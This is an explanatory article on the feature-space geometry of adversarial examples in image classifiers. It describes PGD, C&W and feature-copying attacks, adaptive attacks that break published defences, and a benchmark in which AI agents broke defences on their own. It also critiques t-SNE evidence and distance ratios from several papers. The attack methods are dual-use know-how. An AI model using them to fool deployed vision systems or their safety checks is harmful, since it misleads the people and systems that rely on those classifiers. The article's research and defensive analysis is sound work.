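# Latent-space geometry of adversarial examples: why attacked images end up inside a false class

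## Features, class means and adversarial attacks

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "truck", "bird" and "deer". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to sort from labelled examples. Someone who knows how a network computes its answer can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network puts it in the wrong class, often with high confidence. Such a picture is called an adversarial example, or an attacked image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly until somebody adds a faint pattern of noise, and then labels a gibbon.

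Vision models are still vulnerable to adversarial images after more than a decade of research. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) built attacked images with techniques about ten years old, using only publicly available vision models. The same images also misled commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They call the robustness of machine vision "still largely unsolved".

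A network computes a long list of numbers from an image's pixels before it assigns a label. This list can be treated as a point in a space, usually called latent space or feature space. Researchers have found that attacked images fall among the natural (unmodified) images of the wrong class in this space, and by some accounts near the middle of that class. They disagree about whether "the middle" is literally right, and whether keeping attacked images out of the wrong classes in this space makes a network harder to fool.

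### The feature space of a classifier

It helps to cut the network in two just before its last layer. The long first part is the feature extractor, $h$. It takes an image $x$ and returns a vector $h(x)$, the image's features, which in a mid-sized network might be 512 numbers. The layer that outputs them is the penultimate layer. The short second part is a linear layer, which holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$ and computes one score per class:

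$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$$

These scores are called logits. The final operation, softmax, turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 4 for truck, 2 for bird and 0 for deer become probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit.

The network does nearly all the difficult computation in $h$, because the linear layer can only separate classes with flat boundaries. The decision boundary between truck and bird is the set of points where the two logits are equal, $(w_{truck} - w_{bird}) \cdot h + b_{truck} - b_{bird} = 0$, which is a hyperplane in the 512-dimensional feature space. In pixel space the same boundary is bent and folded, because $h$ is far from linear. A tiny step in pixels can therefore be a very long step in features.

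The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the natural images of class $c$. In networks that have trained for a long time, the features of each class cluster tightly around this mean, a tendency known as neural collapse. Picking the class with the nearest mean then reproduces the network's predictions. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this rule as a classifier in its own right.

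Calling a point "deep inside" a class can therefore mean that it lies far beyond the decision boundary or that it lies close to the class mean. The region that the linear layer assigns to "bird" is usually unbounded, and most of it contains no bird images. An attacked truck image could lie far past the boundary and still be far from any natural bird image.

### How an attack finds its image

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. For a natural image $x$ with true class $y$, an attacked image $x'$ is one that differs from $x$ by a small amount and that the network misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular false class $t$ that the attacker chose beforehand.

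The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, sets how small the change to an image must be. Most experiments on this subject limit the change to each pixel value separately. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight. Su and colleagues treat this as the community's standard setting for CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

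The attack that recurs most often is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It reuses the machinery of training. When a network trains, an algorithm lowers a quantity called the loss (typically the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability) by adjusting the weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to make the loss go up:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(f(x^k), y)\right)\right)$$

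Here $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $f$ is the whole network and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so every value moves up or down by the full step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has left the budget back within it.

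Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, with a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. If the gradient there is positive, the first step moves the value to 122. Three more steps in the same direction bring it to 128, the edge of the budget. A fifth would make it 130, so the projection clips it back to 128. If the gradient has turned negative by then because the other pixels have changed, the fifth step moves the value to 126. Su and colleagues run ten such steps. None of these changes is visible, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the attack moves all of them together in the direction that most increases the model's loss.

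A targeted attack replaces the label $y$ in the formula with the target label $t$, and the plus sign with a minus, so that it lowers the loss for the target class. The difference matters when comparing experiments, because a targeted attack moves an image towards one chosen class, while an untargeted attack moves it away from its true class without specifying where it should end up.

As written, PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, even after the label flips. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points within the perturbation budget around the same image. The loss climbed steadily and levelled off after a small number of steps, at similar heights from every start. The C&W attacks, named after Carlini and Wagner, instead search for the smallest change that fools the network.

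### Training against attacks, and attacking the defence

Mądry and colleagues also gave the most durable defence its usual form. Adversarial training looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the worst permitted version of this image. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: choose weights that do well even on those worst versions. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of training images, the training program runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, keeps the true labels, and updates the weights on the attacked images. Then it does the same with the next batch, against a slightly different network, so the attacks are always fresh.

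Adversarial training partly protects a network against attacks but lowers its accuracy on natural images. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) compared an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 with an undefended one, trained only on natural images. The undefended network classified 95% of natural test images correctly and none of the images attacked with PGD. The adversarially trained network classified 87% of the natural images correctly and about 46% of those under a 20-step PGD attack.

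Researchers have proposed many other defences, but most of the promising results did not last, usually because researchers tested the defences against attacks that took no account of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, with full use of that knowledge and limited only by the threat model (the agreed rules on what an attacker may know and change). If the defender then modifies the defence, the attacker gets to adapt again. The attacker is given this advantage because a defence that works only while nobody knows about it is a poor basis for security.

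Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, pushing the accuracy of each well below its published figure, even though nearly all had already survived some kind of adaptive test by their developers. One of their techniques works against detectors that reject images whose features look abnormal for the predicted class. The attacker picks a natural image of another class and searches for a small change to $x$ that reproduces that image's features at some inner layer. The features then look normal because they are nearly a copy of normal ones. A detector that relies on where attacked images usually fall in feature space must therefore also handle attackers who can choose that location.

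Work of this kind has started to be automated, which Tramèr and colleagues thought was impossible. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) found that AI agents working on their own could break 37% of a set of real published defences.

### Measuring closeness, and drawing it

To say that an attacked truck lies "near" the birds one needs a distance between feature vectors, and two are in common use. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, $\|a-b\|$. Cosine distance ignores length and compares direction only:

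$$D(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The two can disagree sharply. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean terms, but they point the same way and their cosine distance is 0. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) are only 1.4 apart, with a cosine distance of 0.04. An attack that sends an image in the direction of the bird mean but well beyond it would therefore look like a bullseye by one measure and a wide miss by the other. (Mao and colleagues take the absolute value of the fraction, so that opposite directions count as close. Where the features are never negative, as in many networks, this changes nothing.)

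Distances in 512 dimensions are hard to picture, so papers in this field often print a t-SNE plot instead. The name stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. The method takes the feature vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ and first converts distances into neighbour probabilities. For each point $i$ it computes

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|h_i-h_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|h_i-h_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

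which is high for the nearest points and falls off quickly. The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a number the user chooses and which goes by the name of perplexity. It averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ to get one value for each pair, places the points on a flat page, computes a similar set of probabilities from the distances on the page, and shifts the points about until the two sets agree as well as they can. The penalty for disagreement is heaviest when true neighbours end up far apart on the page.

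A t-SNE plot is good at showing which points are neighbours, but much less good at showing how spread out clusters are or how far apart they lie. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) generated two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and t-SNE drew them about the same size. This happens because $\sigma_i$ adapts to local density, so t-SNE expands dense groups and shrinks sparse ones. They also placed three clusters so that one pair was five times as far apart as another, and at many settings the plot showed all three at equal distances. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual-analysis papers that use dimensionality reduction, 75 of them with t-SNE. From earlier tests of these methods, they conclude that t-SNE is suitable for finding neighbours and clusters, but not for judging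 distance, density or how well separated two classes are.

Judging whether a point is central is harder, and the literature disagrees about how well t-SNE shows this. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE as suitable for spotting outliers, largely because people in a user study did this better with t-SNE than with older methods. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that no finished t-SNE plot can show a point as extremely remote, however remote it really is, and finds that in practice the method often draws distant outliers inside a cluster. In one of the paper's tests, on financial records for 5,050 users including 50 fraudsters, a plain linear projection kept most of the fraudsters apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the other users.

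The formula above shows how this can happen. If the features of one attacked image move ten units in a direction perpendicular to all the other data, then by Pythagoras its squared distance to every other point grows by 100. The factor $\exp(-100/2\sigma_i^2)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and the image's own neighbour probabilities do not change. The image becomes a less probable neighbour for the other points, but its own probabilities still add up to one, so the algorithm still pulls it towards some of them.

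Bergam and colleagues have the stronger argument here. A user study can show that t-SNE often reveals outliers in the datasets its participants saw, but that finding may not carry over to attacked images, which are unusual points by construction. Li and Mossel (2026) add in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that when points are spread at random over a high-dimensional sphere, so that nearly all are about equally far apart, the best possible score under t-SNE's own objective comes from drawing almost all of them in one tiny clump. A plot that shows attacked trucks surrounded by birds is therefore decent evidence that their nearest neighbours are birds, but weak evidence that they are close to the bird mean. Establishing how close they are to the mean requires measuring distances in the original feature space.

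Mao and colleagues describe the attacked images of an undefended network as having moved to the centre of the false class. It is strange that the images end up so far past the decision boundary, because an untargeted attack only has to cross it. An attack on a truck succeeds as soon as one wrong logit, say the one for bird, exceeds the truck logit. One would therefore expect attacked images to collect just past the boundary. Mao and colleagues rely on something like this in the same paper when they design their training method, remarking that an attacked image "tends to be closer to the decision boundary".

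## Attacked trucks among the birds: the 2019 experiment that reported the collapse

The two remarks by Mao and colleagues could both be true because they concern different networks. The remark about the centre of the false class describes an undefended network, while the one about the decision boundary comes from the design of their training method, where the attacks target a network that is already becoming harder to fool. The claim about the centre is more surprising, and the evidence for it is weaker than the wording suggests.

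The 2019 experiment compared four networks on CIFAR-10. All were wide residual networks with the same architecture, whose penultimate layer outputs 640 numbers. The first was undefended, and the second used ordinary adversarial training. The third used adversarial logit pairing, which also penalises the network when an image and its attacked version get different logits. The fourth used the paper's own method, a triplet loss that pulls an attacked image's features towards its true class and pushes them away from a false one. All the attacks were untargeted.

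### The deer and the trucks

The first piece of evidence is a set of t-SNE plots. Mao and colleagues attacked 1,000 natural deer images from the CIFAR-10 test set and plotted the features of the attacked images, coloured by false class, along with those of 500 natural deer images in grey. In the undefended network, the attacked images form separate groups according to the class the network now gives them. In the networks with adversarial training or logit pairing, the groups are closer together but still distinguishable. In the triplet-loss network, the attacked images form a single cluster. The supplement contains plots for the other nine CIFAR-10 classes.

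It makes sense that the deer scatter, because an untargeted attack moves each image towards whatever wrong class is easiest to reach from it, so one deer may become a horse and another a bird. Mao and colleagues also infer "large margins" between the groups from the plot. This inference is less safe, because Bergam and colleagues prove that for any well-clustered dataset there is another with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but arbitrarily weak separation between its clusters.

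The plots used to support the word "centre" cover only two classes, trucks and birds. They show natural images of both, with red triangles for attacked trucks that the network labels as birds. In the undefended network, all the triangles lie within the bird cluster, and the caption places them at "the center of the false class". After adversarial training or logit pairing, some triangles separate from the birds, but most are still inside the cluster. With the triplet loss, they lie along its edge. The supplement shows similar plots for frogs labelled as horses.

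Mao and colleagues use "separation margin" to mean the distance between attacked images and the natural images of their false class. This differs from the distance to the decision boundary, because an image far past the boundary can still be far from any natural bird. They want a large margin because an attacked image far from real birds is easier to spot and reject.

The triangles do not represent the same trucks in all four plots, which makes the plots harder to compare. Adversarial training stops about half of the attacks, so the triangles in the second plot are only the trucks that it failed to protect. Some of the trucks it protected may be triangles in the first plot but not in the second.

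The paper's wording also varies in ways that change the claim. In the abstract, Mao and colleagues claim only that the attack shifts features closer to the false class. In the introduction they write that attacked images "often spread across the false class distribution", and they use the word "center" when discussing the plots. If attacked trucks were spread across the bird class in the same way as the birds themselves, most would be far from the centre.

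### Two distance ratios

To put a number on the separation margin, Mao and colleagues compare two average distances. Let $N_c$ be the features of the natural images of class $c$, and let $A_c$ be the features of the attacked images that the network wrongly assigns to $c$. With $D$ as the cosine distance and $M$ as the number of classes, the false-class distance ratio is

$$r_c = \frac{\frac{1}{|A_c|\,|N_c|}\sum_{a \in A_c}\sum_{b \in N_c} D(a,b)}{\frac{2}{|N_c|(|N_c|-1)}\sum_{\{b,b'\} \subset N_c} D(b,b')}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} r_c$$

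The ratio $r$ is the average distance from an attacked image to a natural image of its false class, divided by the average distance between two natural images of that class. A defender wants $r$ to be high. If natural birds are 0.20 apart on average, and attacked images labelled "bird" are on average 0.22 from them, then $r_{bird}$ is 1.1.

The true-class distance ratio, $r'$, uses the same formula but replaces $A_c$ with all the attacked images made from natural images of class $c$, whichever class they ended up in. A defender wants $r'$ to be low, ideally near 1, because attacked deer images would then be about as close to natural deer images as natural deer images are to one another.

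The ratio $r$ covers only images that fooled the network, while $r'$ also includes the failed attacks. A defence that makes more attacks fail will therefore usually lower $r'$, even if the successful attacks land where they did before.

### What a ratio of 1 means

It is tempting to read an $r$ of 1 as "at the centre". A short calculation shows why that is wrong.

Cosine distance ignores length, so we scale the feature vector of every natural bird image to length 1. We call the scaled vectors $u_1, \ldots, u_n$, their average $m$, and the length of that average $R$. $R$ measures how tight the class is. It equals 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction and shrinks as their directions spread out.

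Now take any other unit vector $v$, such as the scaled features of one attacked truck. Its average distance to the birds is $1 - v \cdot m$, because the average of the products $v \cdot u_i$ is the product of $v$ with the average. (This assumes that the features are never negative.) Averaging the same expression over the birds themselves gives $1 - m \cdot m = 1 - R^2$. Strictly, that includes each bird's zero distance to itself, but in a large class this hardly matters. The attacked truck's own ratio is therefore

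$$r(v) = \frac{1 - v \cdot m}{1 - R^2}$$

If the truck lands exactly in the direction of the bird mean, then $v = m/R$ and $v \cdot m = R$, so

$$r(v) = \frac{1-R}{1-R^2} = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

With $R = 0.9$, the lowest possible score is 0.1 divided by 0.19, or about 0.53. A typical natural bird lies about 26 degrees from the mean direction and scores 1. An outlier scores more than 1, and an image at right angles to the bird mean scores 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

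Attacked trucks would score 1 if they were mixed in among the birds like ordinary birds, but also if they were all packed into one spot 26 degrees from the mean, which would look very different on a plot. Only scores well below 1, close to $1/(1+R)$, are evidence for "the centre". Even then, an image could lie far beyond the mean in the same direction.

### The measured values

The published table of $r$ covers the three trained defences but not the undefended network. Mao and colleagues claim that attacked images reach the centre in the undefended network, but in the published version only t-SNE plots support that claim. An early preprint by Mao and colleagues, in the public repository of the US National Science Foundation, has a row for the undefended network. The table below adds that row to the published figures. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet has small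 photographs in 200 classes. The MNIST budgets are on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| False-class ratio $r$ | MNIST, 0.03 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 25/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (preprint only) | 1.485 | 1.194 | 0.808 | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.929 |
| Adversarial training | 1.288 | 1.308 | 1.053 | 1.007 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
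| Logit pairing | 1.398 | 1.394 | 1.038 | 1.210 | 0.991 | 0.972 |
| Triplet loss | 1.810 | 1.847 | 1.093 | 1.390 | 0.994 | 0.972 |

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the figures for the three defences are identical in the preprint and the published paper, so it is reasonable to compare the undefended row with them. The comparison is less reliable for Tiny ImageNet because Mao and colleagues changed the network between the two versions, and the undefended figures come from the older network.

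The published paper does give the true-class ratio for all four networks:

| True-class ratio $r'$ | MNIST, 0.03 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 25/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.071 | 2.159 | 3.604 | 3.682 | 1.319 | 1.480 |
| Adversarial training | 1.004 | 1.042 | 1.342 | 1.714 | 1.053 | 1.204 |
| Logit pairing | 1.006 | 1.068 | 2.313 | 3.796 | 1.040 | 1.151 |
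| Triplet loss | 1.005 | 1.072 | 1.191 | 1.491 | 1.044 | 1.174 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack on the undefended network clearly moves images out of their true class. At a budget of 8/255, an attacked deer is on average 3.6 times as far from the natural deer as the natural deer are from one another. Adversarial training lowers this ratio to 1.34, but part of the drop comes from attacks that failed. If the half of the images that the network still labels correctly had a ratio of about 1, the fooled half would average about 1.7.

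The undefended figure of 0.81 for $r$ means that attacked images are closer to the natural images of their false class than those images are to each other. This supports the idea that they go deep into the class. Judging how deep requires $R$, which the paper does not report, but the other ratio gives a lower bound on it. Cosine distance as Mao and colleagues define it cannot exceed 1, so for $r'$ to reach 3.6, the average distance within a typical class must be at most 1/3.6, or about 0.28. That makes $R$ at least 0.85, and an image exactly at the centre would have an $r$ of 0.54 or less.

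A score of 0.81 is some way from that. With $R$ at 0.85, it corresponds to an attacked image about 24 degrees from the mean direction, compared with about 32 degrees for a typical natural image. In a tighter class, both angles would be smaller but their ratio would be nearly the same. Attacked images in this network are therefore roughly three quarters as far from the centre as ordinary members of the class. They could fairly be described as more central than most, at least on average, but it would be an exaggeration to say they are at the centre.

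A detection test in the preprint supports the same conclusion. Mao and colleagues modelled each class's features with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped density, scored every image by how typical it was of its best-fitting class, and used low scores to detect attacked images. The usual measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random attacked image scores lower than a random natural one. Guessing gives 50%. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network the AUC was 24%, so the attacked image looked more typical than the natural one in about three comparisons out of four. However, the published version describes fitting the Gaussians to an equal mix of natural and attacked images, which could make attacked images look more typical than they are.

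On MNIST, the undefended network's $r$ is 1.49 at the small budget and 1.19 at the large one, so the attacked digits lie further out than ordinary members of their false class. The same detector caught them easily, with an AUC of 95%. The CIFAR-10 result, where attacked images lie near the middle of the false class, therefore does not hold for undefended networks in general.

For the trained defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all three values of $r$ lie between 1.04 and 1.09, so the attacked images are either mixed in with the false class or slightly outside it. A separate test supports the first reading for adversarial training. Mao and colleagues relabelled each attacked image by a vote of its 50 nearest neighbours in feature space and got 47% right, about the same as the network itself. The neighbours of a fooled image therefore seem to come mostly from a false class too.

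The triplet loss has a much smaller effect in the table than the truck plots suggest. In the plots, it moves attacked trucks from inside the bird cluster to its edge, but in the table it raises $r$ only from 1.05 to 1.09. These results don't contradict each other, because the plots cover one pair of classes and the table averages over ten. The gap in $r$ is wider at 25/255 (1.01 against 1.39) and on MNIST. On Tiny ImageNet there is almost no gap, and at 8/255 plain adversarial training has a slightly higher $r$ than the other methods.

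Comparing $r$ between networks can also mislead, because the denominator, the spread of the natural birds, changes too. A method that packs natural birds more tightly raises $r$ even if the attacked trucks stay as far from them as before.

Mao and colleagues' table does not support their further claim that attacks with larger budgets tend to move features further towards the false class. On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 8/255 to 25/255 lowers $r$ for adversarial training, as they would expect, but raises it for logit pairing (1.04 to 1.21), the triplet loss (1.09 to 1.39) and the undefended network. On MNIST, $r$ barely changes for the three defences. Tiny ImageNet is the only dataset where $r$ falls for all three, and the largest change there is 0.03.

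One possible reason is that a larger budget fools more images, so the average includes images that the smaller attack could not move across the boundary. These may not get far into the false class. This cannot explain the result for the undefended network, where PGD already fools every CIFAR-10 image at 8/255. Attacked images can also leave their true class without settling among the natural images of another. With logit pairing at 25/255, for example, $r'$ is 3.80, the highest value in its table, while $r$ is 1.21.

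### Other attacks and other networks

A NeurIPS reviewer of Mao and colleagues' paper found the shift towards the false class unsurprising, since attacks optimise for that, and added that other papers had already used t-SNE on attacked images in a similar way. The reviewer has a point about the direction of the shift, because an attack that makes the network output "bird" must move the features towards the bird side of the boundary. But that doesn't determine how far the image moves or whether it ends up near any actual birds. The answer differs between MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it has to be measured.

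Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, directly measured the Euclidean distance from each of 1,000 natural and 1,000 attacked images to the class centres. They used a CIFAR-10 network of a different design and attacked the images with JSMA, which alters a small number of pixels to reach a chosen target class. The attacked images had moved towards the centre of the target class. They were closer to it than images of other classes were, but not as close as the natural members of the class.

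This result agrees with Mao and colleagues about the direction in which attacked images move, but disagrees about how central they become. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement, including the attack and the distance measure. The most important is probably that Granda and colleagues pooled the activations of all the network's internal layers, while Mao and colleagues used only the penultimate one. An attacked truck still looks like a truck, and the early layers mostly respond to how an image looks, so including them should keep the attacked truck farther from the bird centre.

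In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) found that the choice of attack matters a great deal. They trained two small networks on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, all undefended, and attacked each in four ways. For attacked trucks classified as birds, for example, they found each image's nearest neighbours among the natural trucks and birds in the training set and calculated what share were trucks. They repeated this at every layer.

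With PGD, the share of true-class neighbours fell almost to zero after several layers in the CIFAR-10 network and in one of the MNIST networks. In the other MNIST network, it dropped only at the end. This matches the picture of trucks surrounded by birds, although neighbour counts alone cannot show whether an image lies in the middle of a class or at its edge. By contrast, images from the minimal-change C&W attack often had more neighbours from the true class than from the false one, even near the last hidden layer. So did images from a related attack that minimises the sum of the changes to all pixels. Images from an attack that changes as few pixels as possible had a slight majority of false-class neighbours.

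A network can call an image a bird while most of its neighbours are trucks because the label depends only on which side of the boundary the image is on. An image that has barely crossed may still be close to many trucks and few birds. The sizes of the changes fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, Pócoš and colleagues' PGD images were on average seven times as far from their originals as the C&W images in Euclidean distance (1.46 against 0.21), even though the largest change to any single pixel value was about the same. PGD made small changes across nearly the whole image, which together moved it much farther than was needed to change the label.

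## How far attacked images travel in networks trained on ImageNet

The experiments so far used small pictures and few classes. ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks trained on it usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. An attacker can therefore change 150,528 values per image, compared with 3,072 in CIFAR-10, and the false class can have nothing in common with the true one. Attacked images travel a long way towards the false class in these networks, but there is less evidence that ordinary attacks take them to its centre.

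### Half a million attacked images

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, attacked each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set ten times. The ten targets were the classes with the lowest predicted probability for that image, so a songbird might have to become a moving van. They used three well-known classifiers of the time, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and looked for a single attacked image $x'$ that would fool all three:

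$$\min_{x'} \; \lambda \, \|x - x'\| + \sum_{i=1}^{3} L(f_i(x'), t)$$

The first term penalises large changes to the pixels, with a weight $\lambda$, instead of setting a fixed limit on them. The second is the loss for the target class $t$, summed over the three networks. The attack ran for 10 to 20 steps. Afterwards, each network classified at most 0.32% of the images correctly, although the true class was still among ResNet-18's top five predictions for 20% of them.

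Dong and colleagues then measured Euclidean distances between features at the last convolutional layer. With $a$ for the features of an attacked image, $N_y$ and $N_t$ for those of the natural images of its true class and its target class, and $\bar d$ for the average distance, their two ratios are

$$r_1 = \frac{\bar d(a, N_y)}{\bar d(N_y, N_y)}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{\bar d(a, N_t)}{\bar d(N_y, N_t)}$$

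The first is the true-class ratio $r'$ with a different distance measure. The second resembles the false-class ratio $r$, but its denominator is the distance between the two classes rather than the spread of the false class. A typical natural image of the true class scores about 1 on both.

| Network | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_1$ after adversarial training | $r_2$ after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
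| AlexNet | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 1.26 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 |

In the undefended ResNet-18, an attacked image is 34% farther from the natural images of its true class than those images are from one another. It is also 24% closer to the target class than a natural image of its true class is.

An $r_2$ of 0.76 shows that attacked images move towards the target class, but not whether they end up deep inside it. That also depends on how far apart the classes are, which Dong and colleagues do not report. Suppose that two natural trucks are on average 10 units apart, two natural birds are also 10 apart, and a truck and a bird are 12 apart. A typical bird then has an $r_2$ of 10/12, or 0.83. The bird mean is about $10/\sqrt{2} = 7.1$ units from a typical bird, so an image exactly at the mean scores 0.59. An attacked truck with a score of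 0.76 would be more central than most birds. But if a truck and a bird are 16 apart, a typical bird scores 0.63 and the bird mean 0.44, so the same attacked truck lies outside the bulk of the class.

The ratio does put a rough limit on how central the images can be. If two classes are equally spread out, images from different classes are on average at least as far apart as images from the same class. The score at the target mean therefore cannot be much above $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. The average score is higher than that in all three undefended networks, so the typical attacked image is not at the target mean.

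The ResNet-18 figures would also fit a simpler explanation, that attacked images are scattered through the target class like ordinary members. If so, and again assuming equal spreads, $r_2$ should be the reciprocal of $r_1$. For ResNet-18 this gives 1/1.34, or 0.75, almost exactly the measured value. But other positions could produce the same two ratios, and the match is worse for VGG-16 (0.79 predicted, 0.73 measured) and AlexNet (0.93 predicted, 0.80 measured).

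Another test in the same paper counts against that picture. Dong and colleagues ran a Gaussian test like the one in Mao and colleagues' preprint, but fitted it to natural images only and scored each image against the class the network gave it. The attacked image was less typical than the natural one in 82% of comparisons for AlexNet, 85% for VGG-16 and 93% for ResNet-18, compared with only 24% in Mao and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10.

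Attacked images can be at a typical distance from the target class and still be unlikely under a Gaussian model of it. An average distance treats all directions alike, while a Gaussian heavily penalises deviations in directions in which natural images of the class hardly vary. The difference from CIFAR-10 is harder to explain, because the experiments differ in almost every respect. Mao and colleagues used an untargeted attack and measured at the penultimate layer. Dong and colleagues measured a layer that is followed by three more in AlexNet and VGG-16, and the features may move further towards the target in those later layers.

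The last two columns of the table come from networks that Dong and colleagues trained further on attacked images, with an added penalty on the distance between an image's features and those of its attacked version. The attacked images now appear to be back in their true class, but they are the same half a million images, made to fool the original networks and not the retrained ones. When Dong and colleagues ran a simple one-step attack directly on the retrained networks, with a budget of 5/255, accuracy fell to between 4% and 10%. The columns therefore show that the networks learned to undo an old attack, but not where a new one would send the images.

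For each neuron, Dong and colleagues collected the 1% of natural images and the 1% of attacked images that activated it most. Neuron 147 in VGG-16 seemed to detect bird heads in natural images. Among attacked images, it fired for many kinds of objects, most of which the attack had caused the network to classify as birds, but it did not fire for those that actually showed birds.

In general, the more specialised a neuron was on natural images, the more its response to attacked images followed the target class and the less it followed what the picture showed. Neurons that respond to colours and textures were less affected, which fits the finding by Pócoš and colleagues that attacked images keep their true-class neighbours in the early layers of a network. The test is biased because the top 1% contains only the images on which the attack moved that neuron most. It shows that an attack can activate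 a bird-head neuron when the picture contains no bird, but an average attacked image may activate it only weakly.

### Copying the features of a chosen image

An attacker can also ignore labels and copy another image's features, as Tramèr and colleagues did to get past detectors. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image $x_s$, such as a truck, and a guide image $x_g$, such as one particular photograph of a sparrow. They then searched for a slightly altered truck with the sparrow's features:

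$$\min_{x'} \; \|h_k(x') - h_k(x_g)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

Here $h_k$ gives the features at layer $k$, and $\delta$ limits the change to any pixel value, usually to 10 out of 255. Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, and its penultimate layer of 4,096 numbers. The formula contains no label, but CaffeNet assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 of 100 random pairs, and never to the source's class.

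The table below gives the distance from the altered image to the guide, as a fraction of the distance at which the source started.

| Remaining distance to the guide | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer, trained network | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Penultimate layer, random orthonormal weights | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Second convolutional layer, trained network | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

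With a perturbation of 10/255, the truck image moves 88% of the way to the sparrow photograph in latent space. It is then usually much closer to that photograph than sparrow photographs are to their nearest neighbours. Only 8% of the altered images stay as close to their source image as two images of the source's class are to each other on average.

To find out whether the altered images also had neighbours like those of a natural image, Sabour and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of each altered image with those of its guide, leaving out the guide itself. In CaffeNet, all three matched in 71% of cases and at least two matched in 95%. The overlap was at least as high in five other networks, reaching 91% and 100% in one trained to recognise scenes.

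They also ran two tests for outliers. In one, they fitted a local Gaussian model to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and compared how well the altered image fitted it with how well the five held-back neighbours and ten more distant ones did. In the other, they compared the directions from the altered image to the reference neighbours with the directions from the guide to the same neighbours, since these directions span a narrower range from an outlier than from a point among the neighbours. In both tests, the altered images looked like ordinary members of the neighbourhood. This is partly to be expected, because they were placed almost on top of a natural image, but the tests also show that the small remaining difference between the altered image and the guide does not lie in an unnatural direction.

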